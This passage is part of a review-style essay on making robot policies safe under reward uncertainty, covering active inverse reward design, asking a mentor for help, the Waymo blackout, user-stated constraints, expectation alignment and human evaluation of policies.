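Information gain does not always measure how useful a question is, though. Suppose the delivery robot can ask either whether red ground is much worse than paving, which is true only under H2, or whether paving has a high penalty, which is true only under H3. Each question separates one hypothesis from the other two, so each has an information gain of 0.92 bits. But the question about red ground raises the robot's average return from −8.33 to −6.33, while the question about paving raises it only to −7.33. A robot that chose by information gain would have no preference between them.

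In simulations with 20 questions, the method generalised better than ordinary inverse reward design and often recovered the true reward function. A simulated designer answered the questions, and Mindermann and colleagues had not tested the method on real people. They note that, like ordinary inverse reward design, it can't learn the reward for a feature that is absent from the training environment, however many answers it gets.

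*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by asking about places the robot meets after training. The method groups these places into batches, asks the same question about each place in a batch, and updates its belief about the reward function. Meanwhile, a cautious planner avoids places where the reward hypotheses disagree. In a simulated grid, the method found the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, while the earlier method came close after about 50 but did not find it. When each batch introduced new features, the new method needed about 40 answers.

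The cautious planner had its own problem, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". While the robot was still uncertain about the reward, it often stayed near its starting point instead of heading for the goal. Liampas adds that with a very large penalty for uncertainty, a robot might choose an action it knew to be harmful over a good one it was unsure about. This study also used a program that knew the true reward to give all the answers, and real people would find it harder to judge a reward function from its weights.

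### Can asking guarantee safety?

Most learning algorithms improve by trying things and correcting their mistakes, which does not work if a mistake cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. At each step the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the aim is to maximise the product of these chances. This is demanding, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand steps.

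Their first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their second result is that the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking ever more rarely, if two assumptions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. They call the second assumption local generalisation. Formally, following the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of staying safe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed number L.

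In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent must also earn a high reward, in a world with no resets. Its average reward is guaranteed to approach the mentor's, and its requests for help are guaranteed to become rare. The reward guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can become just as careless.

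The bound also guarantees only very slow learning when situations have many features. With n features, the bound on total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.1 per step would take a million steps with two features and 10²² with ten. Real systems may learn much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

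Unlike a robust policy, this kind of agent doesn't need a hypothesis that predicts harm. It asks a person when a situation is far from those it knows, so a delivery robot built this way could phone someone about red ground even if H2 were missing. Its weak point is its measure of distance, which still fails if the camera software confuses red clay with brick paving.

Experiments suggest that unfamiliar situations are hard to detect in practice. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes tests on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. An ensemble method for deciding when to ask did no better than asking at the start of randomly chosen levels.

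The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability, and under the other, it had a random chance of asking at each step, so an agent stuck for a long time was likely to get help. Plaut points out that the random rule worked because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. An agent pursuing a harmful goal might achieve it before asking for help.

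### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. This illustrates what can happen when many machines ask for help at once, though it is not evidence about robust policies. The cars were following a rule that engineers had designed and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, do not optimise a policy over reward hypotheses.

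According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before going. The company added this check during its early deployment, out of caution, and it worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage and did not say how many requests the cars sent or how long the delays lasted.

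Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that mobile phone networks had also failed. It warned that hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, reported that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing them may require moving them in a certain order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

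The delivery robot's threshold has the same problem, because it assumes that every call loses the same number of points. Suppose a robot loses 5 points for a call that is answered at once, plus 3 for each minute on hold, and each call takes a minute. If roadworks send ten robots to the same fork together and there is one operator, the tenth robot waits nine minutes and loses 32 points. That is far more than it could lose on either route under any hypothesis, yet a robot that learned the usual loss on quiet days would still call. Each request is sensible on its own, but the requests are not independent because the same roadworks caused them all.

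Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. Doing nothing may be fine in a warehouse, but a car that does nothing at a junction blocks traffic. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A fallback like this has to be ready before the operators are overwhelmed.

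Waymo later changed when its cars ask a person for help. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was giving the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, which Waymo said would let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a sensible remedy because the cars were all uncertain about the same thing, and one piece of information could settle it for all of them. But a car that asks less relies more on its own judgement, including in situations that only look like a power cut.

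In November 2026, Waymo recalled its taxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a taxi trying to pass a highway patrol car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. California had already barred the taxis from its freeways that month, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan does not link the recall to the changes made after the blackout, or say whether the taxi had requested help. But police officers also directed traffic by hand during the blackout, and a car that does not recognise an officer's signal as an instruction has no reason to request help interpreting it.

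## Adding and testing human expectations

A robot asks for help only when its belief or its sensors give it a reason to, and a robust policy matches people's idea of safety only if the belief happens to produce behaviour they consider safe. Some researchers instead build people's expectations into the method. A person may state them as a rule, or the method may infer what the person had in mind from a reward function or from how carefully the person acts. Designers can also ask people to judge the finished policy, though researchers working on robust policies have rarely done this.

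### Rules that the user states

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, argue that people who apply a learning algorithm have no practical way to forbid a behaviour. A user who wants a robot never to hurt anyone can't tell which neural networks would be safe. Adding a penalty for hurting people isn't enough, because the algorithm may still return a network that hurts them.

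In their framework, which *Science* published in a later version in 2019, the user supplies a measure g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a probability δ of failure that the user will tolerate. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns for those data. If δ is 0.05 and many users ran the algorithm on separate data, no more than about one in twenty would get an unacceptable policy. The algorithm estimates g for a candidate policy, uses a standard statistical test to allow for a misleadingly good estimate, and rejects the candidate if it might break the rule.

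In one experiment, the researchers predicted the university grades of 43,303 real students from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were much too high for men and too low for women. The researchers required that the average errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05, and the new algorithm met this limit with a probability of about 95%.

In another, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The rule was that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more common than under the current treatment. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed doses that made it more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did, and it found better treatments with three to six months of data. Like baseline regret, its rule compares a new policy with an existing one,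 but it uses recorded outcomes instead of reward hypotheses.

The owner of the delivery robot's destination might allow damage to the garden on at most one trip in 100. The robot has no records of anyone crossing red ground, so it can't show that the shortcut meets this limit, and it stays on the pavement. H3 doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't mention the pavement. Even if the shortcut is harmless, the robot would need 299 supervised crossings without any damage before the owner could be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

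### Conflicts and unforeseen hazards

Thomas and colleagues considered robust optimisation as an alternative and rejected it, mainly because it does not settle conflicts between objectives. A robust method guards against uncertainty, but if people want both fast deliveries and an undamaged garden, someone still has to decide how much delay to accept to protect the garden.

They use invented data on job applicants from two groups to show how hard it is to set a penalty's weight. Ordinary linear regression, which predicts an applicant's aptitude from the quality of their résumé, favoured one group by 0.67 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. More data would not help, because the most accurate line is biased. If the user adds a penalty for bias at half the right weight, the bias stays well above the target, and at double the right weight, the predictions are needlessly inaccurate. Finding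 the right weight takes data and analysis that the user may not have. A limit on the bias is much easier to choose, because it has the same units as the predictions.

A robust method doesn't need a single exchange rate, because it treats the rate as one of the things the robot is unsure about and hedges between the hypotheses. But the robot's behaviour then depends on the probabilities in its belief and the degree of pessimism, which a homeowner can't interpret any better than a penalty weight. Homeowners can understand a limit such as "one trip in 100" and discuss it with their neighbours.

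The more serious objection is that people can't state a rule against every hazard. Mohammedalamen and colleagues count this framework among the methods that give a system prior knowledge of what is safe. They accept that such knowledge would work well in their digit task, where a designer could label the help action as safe. But safety depends heavily on the task, and it takes more work to specify in complicated tasks, where guarantees would be most useful. Sinha and colleagues agree that nobody could list every common-sense constraint for a household robot, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater or not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old.

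Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't address behaviour the user never considered. They concede slightly too much, because a user can forbid damage to the garden without foreseeing wet cement, late frost or a leaking battery. The rule does fail when nobody records the damage, or when conditions change so much that the old data are no guide.

Learned caution has a different weakness, since an ensemble of networks may agree on a mistake. A designer could therefore combine it with the user's rules, accepting a robust policy only if it also passes them. Mohammedalamen and colleagues would probably accept this, because they want automated caution to "enhance, *not replace*, human judgement".

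### Inferring what the person expected

A person who writes a reward function usually has some outcome in mind. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define a reward function as misspecified if optimising it can lead to behaviour that breaks the person's expectations. They trace many such failures to the person's false beliefs about the world.

In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is wrong about which switch leads there. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor therefore favours the wrong switch. This result depends on the robot being unable to act in the final states, so that rewards attach only to pressing the switches. A reward for the safe state itself would have worked. But people often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal, and the rewards for steps carry over people's mistakes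 about the world.

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. Their algorithm handles two kinds, states to avoid and states to reach. It needs the written reward function and a model of how the person thinks the world works, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the optimal policies in the person's model of the world.
2. Mark every state that none of these policies visits as possibly forbidden, and every state that all of them visit as a possible goal.
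3. In the real world, look for a policy that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states.
4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, and try again.

Suppose the owner of the house writes a penalty of 1 for every cell, including red ones, and believes that a locked gate blocks the shortcut. The gate is open, so a robot that takes the reward function literally crosses the red cell. With Expectation Alignment, the robot considers what the owner would have expected, without needing a hypothesis like H2. The owner believes the long way is the only route, so the red cell may be forbidden, and the robot stays on the pavement without asking. If roadworks close the pavement, it asks whether it has to avoid the red cell.

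The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, and the largest problems took less than four minutes. A modified version of inverse reward design broke about one to six expectations per problem, but that comparison is not very informative about robust policies, because the modified version skipped the belief about rewards and did not plan for the worst case. The new method broke none, but this follows from its assumptions, since the researchers gave it the correct model of the person's beliefs and a program that knew the truth answered its questions.

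Real people overlook routes even in a world they understand. The algorithm assumes that any state on an optimal route is acceptable, so if an owner doesn't notice that their reward function favours the shortcut, the algorithm rules out the possibility that red ground is forbidden. An appendix extends the method to people who plan imperfectly. The printed linear program also mistakenly requires the number of visits to a goal to be at least zero. Every policy satisfies that, so anyone who implements the method should use a small positive number instead.

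### Doing what people expect, within limits

Explicable planning makes a robot behave as an observer would expect, given what the observer believes. This can be dangerous if the observer is wrong. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm handing someone a box. The person expects the arm to put the box at the nearer of two spots, where it might knock over a cup. This hardly matters if the cup is empty, but a full cup could spill and cause an electric shock, and the person can't tell from their seat whether the cup is full.

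Their method maximises the return in the person's model of the world, subject to a limit in the robot's own model:

maximise J_person(π) subject to J_robot(π) ≥ δ · J_robot(π*)

Here π* is the robot's best policy and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The robot puts the box where the person expects unless that would lower its own return too much.

The method can also make a robot more careful than it needs to be. In one simulation, a robot could walk safely along the edge of a cliff and earn 94 points, but a human observer believed that it might slip. Staying as far from the edge as possible earned 90 points. With δ at 90/94, or about 0.957, the robot may take the route that the observer expects. Changing the policy to suit the observer makes most sense in a case like this, where a safe policy looks dangerous.

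The limit depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, as worst-case scores do. Suppose the delivery robot knows for certain that every cell has a penalty of 1, so the long way returns −6 and the shortcut −3. With δ at 0.95, a policy would have to return at least −2.85, which no policy can do. If delivery earns 10 points, the routes return 4 and 7, and the long way fails because it reaches only 57% of the best return. If delivery earns 100, they return 94 and 97, and the long way passes. Taking the long way loses three points in each case, so a limit on the number of points lost would avoid this problem.

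A bigger assumption is that the robot's model, including its reward function, is correct. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) say an expert provides the limit, but the expert sets only δ, and the returns come from the robot's model. A robot that is uncertain about its reward has no such model. Its designer could instead limit how far a policy may fall short of the courier under any hypothesis. If the owner expected the robot to use the shortcut, any limit below 6 points would keep it on the pavement because of H2. The limit would also cover only the hypotheses in the robot's belief, so without H2 the robot would cross.

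### How carefully people act

Demonstrations often show that a person avoids something without showing how bad it is. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, point out that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. A worker who steers a robot past a colleague slows down, which shows more about how bad a collision would be than the route alone does.

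In their game, a player crosses a small grid beside a cliff and chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each level of care deducts a fixed number of points. The level a player chooses shows how harmful they think a slip is. In a simplified case where a slip always loses D points and each level of care deducts 1, going from level c to level c + 1 halves the chance of a slip and saves D/2^(c+1) points on average. A sensible player stops when the next level would save less than 1 point. Someone who stops at level 3 must think a slip loses between 8 and 16 points, and someone who stops at level 10 must think it loses between 1,024 and 2,048.

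After 10,000 simulated games, a standard method that ignored the player's care had learned that the cliff was bad, but greatly underestimated how bad. With care included, 100 simulated games by an ideal player were enough to learn how severe the penalty was. When one of the two researchers played ten games, the inferred rewards varied a lot but still showed a severe penalty for the cliff. The result is promising, but the test was very easy because the grid had 24 cells, the player set the level of care by holding down a key, and the player already knew how the game worked. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using a person's speed as a substitute for the key outside games.

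For the delivery robot, a courier slowing down next to red ground would be evidence for H2. But the courier might slow down because the trolley could tip off the kerb, and a route that never comes near red ground would give no evidence. The robot would also have to know how carefully this courier usually moves, because a nervous courier is careful everywhere. Care also depends on what the courier thinks is dangerous, so one who doesn't know about the wet cement will walk past it at normal speed.

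A robot can try to get better demonstrations by telling people what it is missing. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people guided a robot arm. In one task, the robot's reward function did not properly cover a feature related to a nearby person. After an explanation, the demonstrations varied more on that feature, with a standard deviation of 0.099 against 0.022 without guidance, which gives the robot more to learn from. But they also varied more on other features, including 3.4 times as much on one related to a laptop, so part of the effect may be that the explanation made participants move the arm around more in general.

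### A driving test for policies

Daniel Brown, the first author of the BROIL paper, also worked with three colleagues on what they called value alignment verification (2021). As in a driving test, a person gives a system a small number of questions or situations and checks whether its choices fit the person's reward function.

If an owner considers one red cell as bad as ten paved ones, the robot should refuse to cross a red cell to avoid nine paved cells but agree to cross one to avoid eleven. If it follows a single reward function and passes both tests, its penalty for red ground is between nine and eleven times its penalty for paving, and the owner knows what it will do at other addresses too.

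This reasoning fails for a worst-case policy because the reward function it is optimal for changes with the available routes. Suppose a robot with H1, H2 and H3 must pick one route, and the shortcut always replaces two paved cells with one red cell.

| Trip | Paved route, worst case | Shortcut, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 paved cells, or 1 paved and 1 red | −9 | −11 | Pavement |
| 6 paved cells, or 4 paved and 1 red | −18 | −16 | Shortcut |

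The trade is the same on both trips, but the robot makes it only on the longer one, where H3's penalty for paving adds up. An owner who tested it only on the short trip would wrongly conclude that it avoids red ground. Comparing each route with that of a courier who always takes the paved route removes this problem, because the cells that both routes share cancel out. The shortcut then scores +1, −8 and +2 on either trip, and the robot stays on the pavement both times.

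A system can also assess itself. Brown reports methods that let a system determine with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs to learn a task. That could spare people a lot of work, but the confidence comes from the system's own belief, so it can't replace an outside test.

### Who has judged robust policies

The main papers on robust policies measured many things, but not the opinions of people who would have to live with the policies.

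| Work | How the researchers assessed the policies |
|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Returns and baseline regret under the method's own hypotheses |
| Javed and colleagues | Scores in simulated tasks and time spent in risky areas |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Share of runs that entered lava |
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues | Requests for help, choice of low digits, speed and collisions |

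Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with human subjects to future work. Mohammedalamen and colleagues deliberately defined no reward function for the new situations, so they had no score to report and judged caution by eye.

Studies of other methods show that asking people is feasible. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) compared two ways of turning written instructions into reward functions. Online participants rated the resulting policies in a simulated rescue mission and a simulated kitchen without knowing which method had produced which policy. They rated the hierarchical method higher overall, but the two methods got similar ratings for following the safety instruction. Ratings alone can't show whether the policies were equally safe or the participants missed a difference. Over half of the hierarchical method's policies received a perfect score from every participant.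 The share of policies with unanimous perfect scores is a good measure for safety, since an average can hide one person who found the behaviour frightening.

Such ratings can change, however. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar et al., 2023) cites evidence that people's feedback depends on the robot's current policy. Someone who has just watched a reckless robot may find a mediocre one reassuring. Testers should therefore vary the order in which people see the policies.

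### How good is the intuition?

People can't easily judge rare harms from experience. Suppose a driverless taxi injures someone once in a million miles, and a passenger rides ten miles a day. The passenger would ride for about 270 years on average before such a crash, or 135 years if the taxi were twice as dangerous, so they couldn't tell the two apart. They would notice hard braking and small gaps between cars, but these may have little to do with the crash rate. A smooth taxi that often fails to detect cyclists could easily feel safer than a jerky one that always detects them. Crash records from a whole fleet can show which taxi is more dangerous, although they don't measure how frightened the passengers were.

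Judging a reward function is hard too. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants selected the reward functions that would lead to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with a person's preferences. Skill varied widely, as three participants made no mistakes without the score.

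People also disagree for reasons unrelated to skill. Gu and colleagues note that different people who train a robot may have different values, and that some may misstate what is safe, a few perhaps on purpose. In the study with pictures of Seoul streets, the same robot reassured some people and worried others. If a taxi stops during a blackout, its passenger may think that prudent, while the crew of the fire engine behind it may not.

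Rules at least make such conflicts visible. If the homeowner bans the robot from the red ground and a wheelchair user wants it off the narrow pavement, no route satisfies both rules, and somebody has to decide between them. A method that averages their preferences will pick a route without anyone noticing the conflict.

### Deferring to people or correcting them

The best argument for deferring to intuition is that people often know something the belief leaves out. In the delivery example, the careful person is right about the pavement and the robot's calculation is wrong. When a robust policy looks dangerous to people, designers should check the belief before explaining why the policy is optimal.

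Deferring can also sacrifice little reward, as with the four points on the cliff. And surprising behaviour can create new risks, for example if a pedestrian misjudges where a robot will go.

In the cup counterexample, the person expects the nearer spot because they can't see that the cup is full, and a robot that defers to them may give them an electric shock. Deferring is also risky when people ignore a hazard because nothing has happened yet. If people want more caution than the robot does, the usual loss is time, and the robot should normally accept it unless delay is itself dangerous. If they want less, they may be missing a fact that the robot has, and it should hold back and tell them. This asymmetry also limits the damage when the robot is mistaken, because wrongly refusing to put down a box is annoying, while wrongly overriding an objection may hurt someone.

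Telling people works only if it improves their judgement, and higher ratings don't prove that. *XR-DT* (2025) tested a headset that shows a robot's planned path in the user's view of the room. With the same planner, the average trust rating rose from 2.20 to 4.75 when people used the headset, and the safety rating from 2.87 to 3.54. Seeing the path may help people avoid the robot, which would justify some of the increase. But the paper does not report whether people could tell a good plan from a bad one, and a headset that made every plan look trustworthy would also have raised the ratings.

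The study of reward functions is more convincing on this point because its task had right answers, so the researchers could see that the score made people more accurate. A test of robust policies could likewise include policies with known faults, such as one that sends a delivery robot across a flower bed, and check whether an explanation lowers the ratings of those policies while raising the ratings of the others.
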